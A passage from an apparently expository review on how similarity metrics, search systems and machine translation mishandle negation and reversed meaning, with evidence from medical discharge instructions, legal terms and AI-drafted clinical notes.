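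Reading the training data wouldn't help much either, because a reviewer would see every false claim clearly marked as false and would have little reason to ask the finished model who won the 100 metres.

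## Why similarity scores and search miss a reversed sentence

Developers can't read every output, so they rely on automatic scores. Many of these scores measure how similar two texts are, and a sentence is very similar to its negation, so an output that reverses the meaning can still score well. Search tools that look for text resembling a query have the same weakness, as do filters that decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

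### Counting words

Developers of speech recognition usually report the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a patient says these 20 words:

"Um, well, I don't tolerate penicillin, and, uh, I usually take one blood pressure tablet every morning with my breakfast."

- One system drops "don't" and gets everything else right. Its WER is 1/20, or 5%.
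- Another system drops "um", "well" and "uh". Its WER is 3/20, or 15%.

The transcript in which the patient tolerates penicillin scores far better, although any clinician would rate it worse. Some evaluators delete filler words before scoring, which corrects the ranking in this example. But if the second system had dropped "usually", "one" and "my" instead, it would still score worse, even though the doctor would lose nothing important.

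BLEU, long the standard score for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation, called the reference. It lowers the score if the output is too short. METEOR, a similar metric, also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. Its newer versions give less weight to function words, small grammatical words such as "not".

*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) describes an Arabic tweet that ended "may God not forgive you". Twitter's automatic translation dropped the "not". METEOR gave the reversed translation 0.91 and the correct one 0.99.

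A reversed translation can even score higher than a correct one. *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics on pairs of translations. One was good but worded differently from the reference, and the other copied the reference with one serious error, such as an added or missing negation. BLEU mostly scored the corrupted copy higher because it shared more words with the reference. Newer metrics trained on human ratings did better, and those that compared the translation directly with the original did best, probably because the original is in another language and shares few words with either translation.

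### Comparing embeddings

Many newer tools compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, instead of the words themselves. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers at the same position in the two lists, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

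One might expect a sentence and its negation to score −1. But an embedding also records the topic and wording, which the negation leaves almost unchanged. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, the first for topic, the second for wording and the third for polarity:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take aspirin for seven days | (5, 5, −1) | 1 |
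| Take aspirin for seven days | (5, 5, 1) | 0.96 |
| Avoid aspirin for a week | (5, 2, −1) | 0.92 |

The reversed instruction scores higher than the faithful paraphrase, even though the embedding records polarity correctly. The same thing happens in real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers without such neat labels. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96. When one was negated instead of reworded, the similarity was 0.98.

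BERTScore computes an embedding for each token in its context, matches each token in the output with the reference token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity, and averages these similarities. Opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are similar.

Saadany and Orăsan tested whether similarity scores detect reversed meaning by changing single words in 100 restaurant reviews. Some changes were harmless, such as "horrible to us" becoming "horrible to him", and others reversed the opinion, such as "horrible" becoming "nice". The average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), translations of Arabic tweets about mental health still averaged a BERTScore of 0.91 when they contained critical errors.

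### Filters that approve reversed instructions

Software for AI agents often treats two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above a fixed cutoff. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a filter of this kind that was in use. It was meant to catch rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original, and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 of the meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96.

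The lowest similarity among the 56 was 0.83, so the cutoff was far too low, but raising it wouldn't have helped much. Even with the best cutoff for the test data, the filter's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on changed and faithful rewrites) was at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while rewording it faithfully can change nearly every word. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full rewrites shared about 6%.

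Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. The best two of nine embedding setups scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. So embeddings can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase, at least when the amount of rewording is the same. In practice that amount varies, and putting one of these better models into the filter didn't fix it. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category and came from a single project.

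This filter's scores were even less useful for detecting changed quantities and rules weakened from "must" to "should" than for detecting negation. When two documents disagreed, a related tool that removes seemingly redundant documents dropped one of them in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model. A doctor searching for studies of a drug could miss the one that found it didn't work.

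### Can cosine similarity express contradiction?

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, argue that cosine similarity can't do the job even in principle when the task is to find passages that contradict a statement. They credit the argument to *SparseCL* (2024), an earlier method for the same task. It goes like this:

1. The query is "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010." One stored passage agrees with it in other words, and another says 1,400.
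2. To find the contradiction by similarity, the search needs its embedding to be close to the query's.
3. The agreeing passage contradicts the 1,400 figure too, so its embedding must also be close to the contradiction's.
4. The query and the agreeing passage are then close to each other, so the search returns the agreeing passage as though it were a contradiction.

The last step holds only loosely. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so two texts that each have that similarity to a third can be 36 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.805. A contradiction could lie between the query and its paraphrase, closer to each than they are to each other.

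This loophole closes as the number of paraphrases grows. Suppose there are n ways of saying 1,200 and n ways of saying 1,400, and texts that agree have an average similarity of w. Texts that disagree can then have an average similarity of at most w + (1 − w)/n. If w is 0.8, the limit is 0.9 for two phrasings of each claim and 0.81 for twenty. No embedding can make contradictions reliably more similar than agreements across many phrasings, so the argument holds for the task it describes.

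Cosine similarity doesn't have to confuse a statement with its negation. An embedding could put every way of saying "take aspirin" in one region and every way of saying "don't take aspirin" in another. Agreeing texts would then score high and contradicting texts lower. Frias's filter needs this, and so does a search for passages that match the query's polarity. A low score alone still wouldn't identify a contradiction, because unrelated texts would score low too.

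The argument also applies only to closeness. Banerjee and Usbeck add a second score, the clash, to cosine similarity. A trained model gives each passage an extra set of numbers, and the clash grows with the squared distance between the query's set and the passage's. Two paraphrases can both be far from a contradiction while staying close to each other, so the problem in step 4 does not arise.

The test of the clash method used Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact. The method ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 39.9% of queries, compared with 12.1% for SparseCL and 1.2% for cosine similarity alone. But only 1% of the edits added or removed a negation, while 61% changed a number, and the model had mostly learned to record which numbers a sentence mentioned. The results show that a better score is possible, but they are weak evidence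 about how well the method handles negation.

### Search under negation

Search systems find documents mainly through lexical search, which matches words, or dense search, which compares embeddings. Lexical search usually uses a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight. Some systems then rerank the best results with a slower model, such as a cross-encoder, which processes the query and a document together.

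NevIR is the standard test of how search systems handle negation. Each item has two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, and one query for each passage. A system succeeds only if it ranks the right passage higher for both queries, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. The original study found that most systems did no better than chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) confirmed this and found that language models reranking a whole list did best, though still worse than people. On similar pairs, Petcu and colleagues found that most cross-encoders did well, but BM25 and most systems that embed the query and document separately did poorly.

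In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend lexical search for finding contradicting medical evidence. They tested five systems on 188 biomedical claims, 64 of which had contradicting evidence. They scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a correct document counts as 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

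| System | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 combined with dense search | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated versions of the query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns from clinical writing, such as "no evidence of". An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, then checks those sentences. The results suggest that most of the improvement came from the filter, since BM25 without it scored 0.109, and dense search with it was slightly better than BM25 at finding contradictions. Sahoo and colleagues chose BM25 because it had the best overall balance and needed much less computation to run on 30 million documents. The very low score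 of 0.023 isn't a fair measure of dense search, because that system also used a complicated scoring formula that probably suppressed valid contradictions.

A filter for negating words also misses contradictions that don't use them, such as a finding that a drug raised blood pressure when the claim is that the drug lowers it. In an official evaluation on the full collection, human assessors accepted only 5% of the contradictions that the BM25 system returned. Three of the eight systems they assessed found none.

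Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They had a language model edit documents to support the opposite of one of their claims, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. In one pair, the original says that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal, and the edited version says that it often remains elevated. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original above the edited version in 84% of pairs. Two recent dense systems, Qwen3 and Jina, did so in 58% and 56%.

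These figures measure whether a system can tell the two versions apart, not whether it finds the right one. The queries were general topics, so neither version was a more correct answer than the other. BM25 responds to any change in the words it matches, so it may have favoured the originals because the edits removed words that were in the query. The near-equal scores from the dense systems are still a problem, because they give a language model little help in choosing between two versions of a claim when a collection contains both.

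### Negation that is present but outweighed

Image search shows most clearly where the negation gets lost. CLIP, a widely used model, embeds images and text in a shared space, so a search can compare a written query with pictures. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Similarity Is Not Logic* that CLIP ranks images in nearly the same order for "a dog" as for "no dog", and does much the same for other objects. When a query excluded an object, an image without it outscored an image with it only 11% of the time. For five versions that researchers had finetuned, mostly to handle negation, the figure was 9% to 19%.

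Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding of each negated query into two parts, one that matched the object's embedding and a remainder. Ranking images by the remainder alone gave the right order 68% of the time, so the embedding did contain the negation. But the comparison with the image adds both parts, and the part that matched the object was much larger. Amplifying the remainder raised the share of correct comparisons from 12% to about 66%.

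This doesn't work for every kind of negation. For queries such as "neither umbrella nor person", the remainder was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it didn't help. A more reliable fix is to take the negation out of the comparison. The system estimates the probability p that the image contains a dog, and a program then uses 1 − p as the score for "no dog". This got 89% of comparisons right, but it needs the negated object to be identified first, which the researchers did with a language model.

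*NSFL* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It scores a document d as 2 × S(negated query, d) − S(plain query, d), where S is the ordinary similarity score. This doubles the effect of the negation. In the aspirin example, the score of "Take aspirin for seven days" falls from 0.96 to 0.92 and that of "Avoid aspirin for a week" rises from 0.92 to 0.97, so the two are ranked correctly. On NevIR, the method raised accuracy on individual queries by 7 to 10.5 percentage points. The method needs a version of the query without the negation, which NevIR includes but users normally don't provide.

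### Metrics trained to notice negation

Another approach is to train the metric to give negations low scores. BLEURT uses a finetuned BERT model to predict how people would rate a text. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, made NegBLEURT by finetuning a small version of BLEURT on about 62,000 sentence pairs. Most pairs were either paraphrases, labelled 1, or negations, labelled 0. The rest were translations with human ratings.

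They compared it with a standard BLEURT model on a set of translations with deliberate errors, measuring how much each error lowered the score:

| Error | Standard BLEURT | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Changed number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Missing verb | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Misspelling | 0.06 | 0.28 |

NegBLEURT penalised a negation about six times as heavily as the standard model did. But training a metric to penalise one serious error doesn't make it rank other errors by harm. NegBLEURT also penalised a misspelling three times as heavily as a changed number, which would be a poor guide to the risk of those errors on a discharge sheet.

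The same team finetuned an embedding model on this data, which made it better at detecting negation but worse at search. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) also describes this tradeoff. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses training examples written by a language model and reports large gains on negation tests without a loss of general ability.

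### Have newer models closed the gap?

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and a current language model can check whether two passages contradict each other. The best recent test is in *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,736 NevIR queries through a search system that combined BM25 with two newer methods, including recent Qwen3 embeddings. Two models then rescored the top 20 results: BGE, a cross-encoder, and Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded how well each passage met the query on a scale from 0 to 4.

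| System | Right passage ranked higher | Both queries in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Combined search | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| Rescored by BGE | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| Rescored by Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% |

The combined search got both queries right less often than guessing would. Judging by the figures, it got exactly one query right in about 83% of pairs, as happens when a system ranks the same passage higher however the query is worded. Newer embeddings alone had not closed the gap.

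Rescoring with a language model helped a great deal, but Qwen3-14B gave both passages the same grade for 27% of queries, usually the top grade. The original search order then broke these ties, which accounted for 61% of the remaining errors.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test. When people reviewed 76 of the queries, they judged the two passages equally good for 19 of them. In the search test, they preferred one passage for 52 queries and disagreed with the official answer on five of those. On Petcu and colleagues' similar but artificial data, people got both queries right only about 66% of the time. Qwen3-14B is also a fairly small model, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

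Stronger models don't remove the need for similarity scores, though. Running a language model on every document for every query is too slow for a collection of millions, so search systems use words or embeddings to choose which documents the model reads. In Bian and colleagues' test, both passages reached the top 20 for 96% of queries, but the collection had only 2,081 passages. A larger collection would have more passages on the same topic, which could push one or both out of the top 20, and the language model can't correct the ranking of a passage it isn't given.

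## Reversed meaning in medical and legal translation

Automatic scores barely change when a translation reverses a sentence's meaning, so the best evidence on inversions comes from people who read the output. In medicine, most of these readers have judged hospital discharge instructions. They report how often translations are wrong and how often a mistake could harm a patient, but the headline figures combine inversions with other errors.

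### How a translation reverses a sentence

The Turkish warning about running for public office, which lost its "not" in English, comes from a study by Hossain and colleagues of entries to the 2018 and 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competitions. The entries covered 17 translation directions, such as Turkish to English. People had rated each translation, and the organisers adjusted the ratings so that 0 is a given judge's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

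In several translation directions, the best system did worse on sentences with a negation. From Turkish to English, it scored 68.9% lower on them than on all sentences, but that percentage exaggerates the damage because the score only fell from 0.045 to 0.014. The 60.3% drop for Lithuanian, from 0.234 to 0.093, was more than four times as large in absolute terms. For Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh, sentences with a negation scored higher.

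Hossain and colleagues learned more by reading the translations. For five languages, they looked for glaring errors of meaning that involved the negation:

| Translated into English from | How the language usually negates a verb | Sentences with a negation | Share with a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Syllable inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
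| Russian | Separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Separate negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

In Turkish, the negation in "I have not forgotten you" is the "-ma-" in *unutmadım*, which a system can easily lose. Negation is much easier to spot in Finnish, where 175 of the 185 sentences contained an obvious cue. This difference plausibly explains the pattern, but five languages are a small sample, and they also differ in other ways that affect translation, such as how much training text is available.

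Most of these errors were not inversions. For example, one German sentence denied that any personal data had been exchanged, and the translation instead denied an exchange of personnel. Hossain and colleagues report that outright contradictions were rare, so the rates in the table are loose upper limits on the rate of inversion.

A system's overall ranking also did not reliably predict how well it handled negation. One entry in the 2019 Russian-to-English competition came sixth out of 13 across all sentences but last on those with a negation.

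Even a careful word-for-word translation can change what a prohibition covers. In English, "Do not take aspirin and ibuprofen" can mean that the patient should take neither drug or that they shouldn't combine them. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that Hungarian, Russian and Italian allow only the first reading of such sentences. A literal Russian translation would therefore ban both drugs, even if the doctor only meant that the patient shouldn't combine them.

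Some Arabic speakers put the particle that normally means "no" before a verb for emphasis, without negating it. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* gives the example of a tweet meaning "I really want to commit suicide", which Google Translate turned into "I really don't want to commit suicide". The software reversed the meaning in every tweet the researchers found that used the particle this way. These errors came from translating the particle as a negation, whereas most of the inversions described so far came from losing one.

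The researchers took 20,000 Arabic tweets that other people had labelled for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, translated them into English, and ran a program that detects such signs in English text. Where the program didn't detect the labelled signs, they checked the translation by hand. They found about 2,200 mistranslations and judged about 800 of them critical. Because they checked only those translations, these numbers don't give an error rate for Arabic tweets in general.

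About a quarter of the critical errors were grammatical. That category combines errors in negation with errors in prepositions and verb subjects, so the number of inversions is unknown. Dialect words caused more errors, about a third. In one case, Google Translate mistranslated a Gulf Arabic word for "want" as "father", turning a person's statement that they wanted to commit suicide into a report that their father had done so. Anyone screening translated posts for people at risk would miss this writer, just as they would if the translation had inverted the statement.

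Contronyms can lead to inverted translations even when the source text contains no negation. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) examines an Arabic adjective that can mean "awesome" or "terrible". Google Translate rendered praise for "an awesome novel" as "a terrible novel". In its translation of another review, the writer wished for more than five stars to give "this horrible novel". A reader could detect the second error from the wish for more stars, but the first review had no such clue.

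### Five categories of critical error

In 2021, WMT ran a competition for systems that detect critical errors in translations. Specia's guidelines for the translators who labelled the data list five categories:

- toxicity, where the translation adds, removes or distorts hate, violence or profanity
- health or safety risks to the reader
- names of people, places or organisations that are wrong or missing
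- sentiment polarity or negation
- wrong numbers, units, dates or times

A polarity error occurs when a translation adds or removes a negation, with or without an explicit negating word, or reverses the sentiment of a sentence. One official example is "Don't buy this product!" translated as "Do buy this product!" In another example, which involves no negation, a reviewer recommends throwing a product in the garbage, and the translation recommends throwing it in the basket, which sounds like advice to buy it.

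Inversions are hard to count because the categories overlap. The guidelines list "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus", a mistranslation of "Wash your hands", as a safety risk. A translation that told a patient to take a forbidden drug could go in either the safety or the polarity category, so the polarity count alone might miss some of the most dangerous inversions.

Systems in the competition only had to detect whether a sentence contained any critical error, so a system could do well by catching wrong names and numbers while missing reversed meanings. The label also treats a wrong company name and a reversed safety warning as equally critical, a problem that severity scales are meant to address.

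### Discharge instructions in Google Translate

The best-known medical study is by Khoong and colleagues, whose "hold the kidney medicine" example appeared earlier. They used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then put the results back into English, and two clinicians judged each sentence for accuracy and potential harm, with a third settling disagreements.

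Google Translate correctly translated 92% of the 647 sentences into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Clinicians thought that 15 of the 53 Spanish errors (2% of all sentences) and 50 of the 125 Chinese errors (8%) could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm.

Later reports sometimes give the wrong denominator. Taira and colleagues, for example, describe the figures as 2% of Spanish discharge instructions and 8% of Chinese ones, but they are percentages of sentences. This understates the risk to a patient, who takes home a whole sheet with an average of six or seven sentences. If the harmful errors fell at random, about 14% of the Spanish sheets and 41% of the Chinese sheets would contain at least one. The real shares are probably somewhat lower, since errors tend to cluster in sheets that are hard to read or badly typed.

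The risk was also higher in sentences that tell patients what to do. Potentially harmful errors appeared in 6% of Spanish and 16% of Chinese translations of sentences about medication, compared with 2% and 5% for sentences that explained a diagnosis or result. Khoong and colleagues deliberately included many sheets with medication changes, so their overall rates may be higher than in an average emergency department.

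Both translations of the kidney medicine sentence were wrong. The Chinese version had the patient "keep taking" the medicine until they had talked to their kidney doctor, which is more explicit than the Spanish "keep the medication". Khoong told the journalist Linda Carroll that such a patient's kidneys are already getting worse, so the doctor wants the drug stopped until the kidneys recover.

Clinicians rated both versions life-threatening. None of the other seven example sentences that Khoong and colleagues published received that rating in either language. This fits the idea that inversions are unusually severe, but it is weak evidence, because it rests on one sentence and authors choose examples to illustrate a point.

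Some errors were serious without reversing the meaning. The instructions on one sheet were to see the patient's usual doctor the next day for refills and to get immediate care for confusion or severe abdominal pain. The Chinese version merged the two, so that a confused patient was to go to the family doctor for refills the next day and also seek treatment immediately. This could send someone in an emergency to the wrong place.

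Khoong and colleagues didn't count inversions separately, so the exact share of harmful errors that were inversions is unknown. Counting the kidney sentence alone, it is at least one in 15 for Spanish and one in 50 for Chinese.

Taira and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 20 common emergency department instructions into seven languages. They then asked 20 native speakers, none of whom worked in health care, to explain the translations in English. This is a good way to find inversions because someone who reads a fluent but reversed instruction will explain the reversed meaning.

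The volunteers' explanations matched the original meaning in 82.5% of 400 cases. The rate was 94% for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. The Spanish and Chinese rates were close to those in Khoong and colleagues' study, although the judges here were members of the public rather than clinicians. The rates for the other languages are less certain, and those for Vietnamese, Korean, Farsi and Armenian each rest on two readers.

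Taira and colleagues also scored each translation for fluency, adequacy, meaning and clinical severity, but report no separate count of reversed instructions, so the share of harm due to inversions is again unknown.

### Discharge instructions in newer systems

*Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a study in which Ryan Brewster's team compared ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional translators on 20 standard discharge instructions for children's conditions. The machines did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google's had clinically significant errors, compared with 8.3% of the professionals'. These figures combine all kinds of significant error, so they don't show how many translations reversed an instruction.

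*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez, Khoong and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated real emergency department instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian, and ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate. The study put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less, but that figure doesn't separate inversions from other harmful errors.

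Google Translate seems to have improved. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, a conference presentation by Khoong, tested 50 real sets of instructions and found that Google Translate was 89.5% accurate in Chinese, compared with 81% in the 2019 study. GPT reached 94.6%. The two studies used different instructions, so part of Google Translate's improvement may come from easier text.

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) found much less reassuring results in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They tested a Microsoft translation system on 34 sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. The hospital's technical staff preferred this translation-only system because they worried that a general language model would invent content. Professional translators, who didn't know which version came from the machine, scored 148 sections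 of 30 to 80 words each.

The table shows how many sections, and how many whole sheets, had at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient:

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

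The Chinese figures are far higher than Khoong and colleagues' 8%, but the two measure different things. A section has more room for an error than a sentence does, and Martos and colleagues also counted errors that would only delay care. Their reviewers were translators, who may judge a translation more strictly than clinicians do. The professional columns help check for this, since the same reviewers found such an error in more than half of the Chinese sheets that people had translated.

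Martos and colleagues published two examples of the most severe grade, "harms patient", and neither is an inversion. In one, the translation kept the heading for patients who feel unwell but omitted the instruction to take their rescue medicine. In the other, the translated warning for parents to check the position of a feeding tube referred to a "test tube" instead. The severity grades don't distinguish inversions from other errors, so here too the share of harm caused by inversions is unknown.

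Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested ChatGPT-4o on 20 real texts in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its average score for overall quality was 2.4, compared with 3.6 for professional translators and 3.9 when a professional corrected ChatGPT's draft. Across all languages, correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

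Those averages can hide an inversion. If a rater gives 19 translations a perfect 5 for safety and gives a 1 to a twentieth that reverses a drug instruction, the average is still 4.8. Brewster and colleagues' main results therefore can't show how many sentences ChatGPT-4o reversed, or how many reversals the professionals corrected.

In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate (the versions available in September 2024) to translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They report five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. They sorted errors by subject, such as abbreviations or follow-up instructions, so it is unclear whether any of the five reversed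 the meaning. With only four texts, the lack of potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 is weak evidence that it avoids them.

In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting inversions. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini each translate five breast imaging reports for patients, and 50 radiologists rated the translations. Gemini scored highest, at 3.73 out of 5, and GPT-5 lowest, at 3.03. The researchers also checked all 15 translations against the originals for swaps of left and right and found none.

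A left-right swap resembles a negation error because one wrong word can send a surgeon to the wrong breast. Checking for swaps is simple, and researchers could run a similar check for "benign" and "suspicious" or "biopsy" and "no biopsy". But fifteen translations are too few to show that a system is safe, since one that swapped sides in 18% of reports would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no swaps in 15. The prompt also included an instruction to preserve left and right exactly, which most people pasting a report into a chatbot wouldn't think to add.

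Results also differ on which languages are safe. *ChatGPT May Improve Access to Language-Concordant Care* found ChatGPT's patient leaflets mostly usable in Spanish and Russian but not in Mandarin, whereas Kong and colleagues found Chinese translations more accurate than Russian ones. Brewster and colleagues' raters scored ChatGPT-4o and the professionals about equally in Bengali, which is often classed as a language with little digital text. Machines have done consistently well only in Spanish. A hospital can't assume that a good result in one language, or for one kind of document, will hold for another.

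### Measuring the missing figure

Most of these studies would have been too small to give a reliable inversion rate even if they had counted inversions. If a system reversed the meaning of one sentence in 500, a study of 647 sentences would find one or two reversals on average, and about 27% of the time it would find none. An error rate of one in 500 would still matter to a hospital that sends out thousands of sheets a year.

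A more efficient design would sample only sentences where an inversion is likely to be dangerous, such as those that forbid something, stop a drug or rule out a diagnosis. Hossain and colleagues did something similar for news and found about 140 negation errors from 1,308 sentences with a negation. The sample would also need sentences like "Hold the kidney medicine", which a search for "not" would miss because they have no negating word.

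Recording whether each translation reversed the original meaning would have added little work for reviewers, because the clinicians in Khoong and colleagues' study had already compared each translation with the original and graded the harm. Researchers could then work out how much of the harm comes from inversions, and whether inversions are worse on average than wrong numbers or omissions.

US rules under the Affordable Care Act require a qualified person to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential. Counting inversions would help that reviewer decide which sentences to read most carefully.

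### "Enjoin" and other legal terms

Many words have special meanings in law. Killman's *Machine translation and legal terminology* gives the example of "complaint", which in everyday English expresses dissatisfaction but in US law can mean the document that starts a lawsuit or one that sets out grounds for a criminal charge. A system that picks the wrong sense usually produces a confusing sentence, but if the word is a contronym, the sentence can be clear and mean the opposite of the original.

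Vinay Prabhu and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2021 with the sentence "The court enjoined the violence", which means that the court prohibited it. MultiLingual's *Study Explores Areas of Improvement in Machine Translation* reports that the Kannada translation suggested the court had ordered the violence. The researchers then translated the sentence into 109 languages and back into English. According to The Hindu's *Google translation AI botches legal terms 'enjoin,' 'garnish'*, 88 of the back-translations meant that the court had called for violence, 10 meant that it had prohibited violence, and the other 11 had different problems.

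The figure of 88 is based on round trips, so some of the reversals may have happened in the translation back into English. The test also covered only one short sentence without context and used 2021 software. Current language models draw on much more context and probably do better, particularly when the rest of a judgment makes clear what the court did.

The error in "enjoined the violence" is also one of the easier ones to catch, because courts rarely order violence. If a translation of "The court enjoined the sale of the house" said the court had ordered the sale, a reader would have much less reason to doubt it, and the family living there might move out.

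The surrounding words can affect which meaning the software chooses. When the researcher Abubakar Abid translated short phrases with "enjoin" into Turkish and back, the results had "people" and "Muslims" ordering violence and the "government" and the "CIA" outlawing it. The software seems to have chosen a meaning based on associations with the subject of the sentence, which adds prejudice to the inversion.

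Reversals like these can also get into training data. Developers often create paraphrases for training by translating text into another language and back. Prabhu told reporters that this process handles contronyms poorly. A system trained on a pair that matches "enjoined" with "ordered" in the wrong context would learn the reversal as a correct paraphrase.

Google replied that machine translation is only a complement to specialised professional translation. Prabhu and colleagues were concerned that users see no warning or confidence score next to a doubtful translation. Such a warning would serve the same purpose as the flagged gap in the aspirin sheet. A system that can't tell which meaning of "enjoin" applies could show both, which would take the reader a moment longer but avoid reversing the meaning without warning.

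Some ordinary words in contracts are just as risky. "The tenant may not leave in June" can mean that the tenant is forbidden to leave or that they might stay, and a translator has to choose if the target language uses different verbs for permission and possibility. Similar-looking words can also mislead. Translated word for word into German, "You must not sign" becomes "Sie müssen nicht unterschreiben", which means "You don't have to sign".

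Evaluations of legal translation can easily miss these errors for the same reason that the medical studies do. *MILPaC* (2023), a benchmark for translating legal text into Indian languages, had law students rate how well each translation preserved the meaning and whether it was suitable for legal use. The students also noted types of error, including mistranslated terms, extra words, untranslated passages and factual inconsistencies. A reversed clause could be recorded as a mistranslation or an inconsistency, the same labels used for much milder errors. One student gave the lowest possible score to a Bengali translation that garbled the term "confidentiality rings", so a translation that reversed who may see the confidential papers could not have scored lower.

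Missing punctuation can also cause a translation to omit a crucial fact. *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation* (2026) tested the headline "Police say suspect confessed lawyer denies claim". One system's Marathi version left out the confession and said only that, according to the police, the suspect's lawyer had denied the claim. This is an omission rather than a reversal, but it leaves the reader with only the denial. When the researchers added a comma and a full stop, every model tested translated the confession correctly. The systems they had trained to handle missing punctuation did so without the added punctuation.

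## Contradictory summaries and transcripts in medicine and beyond

Most of the translation studies graded harm without recording which errors reversed the meaning. Research on AI-written medical notes comes closer to counting these reversals directly. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model draft the note. Either the transcription or the drafting can reverse the meaning, and different studies have measured each stage.

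### Negation errors in 450 consultation notes

The largest count of drafting errors comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose error classification appeared at the start. They ran 18 rounds of testing, each with 25 transcripts and a different prompt or workflow. Most of the transcripts were of mock consultations in which actors played the patients. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes, and clinicians wrote one round of notes for comparison.

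Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and searched the transcript for relevant information that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript didn't support. Asgari and colleagues call these hallucinations and divide them into four types:

| Type | Sentences | What the note does |
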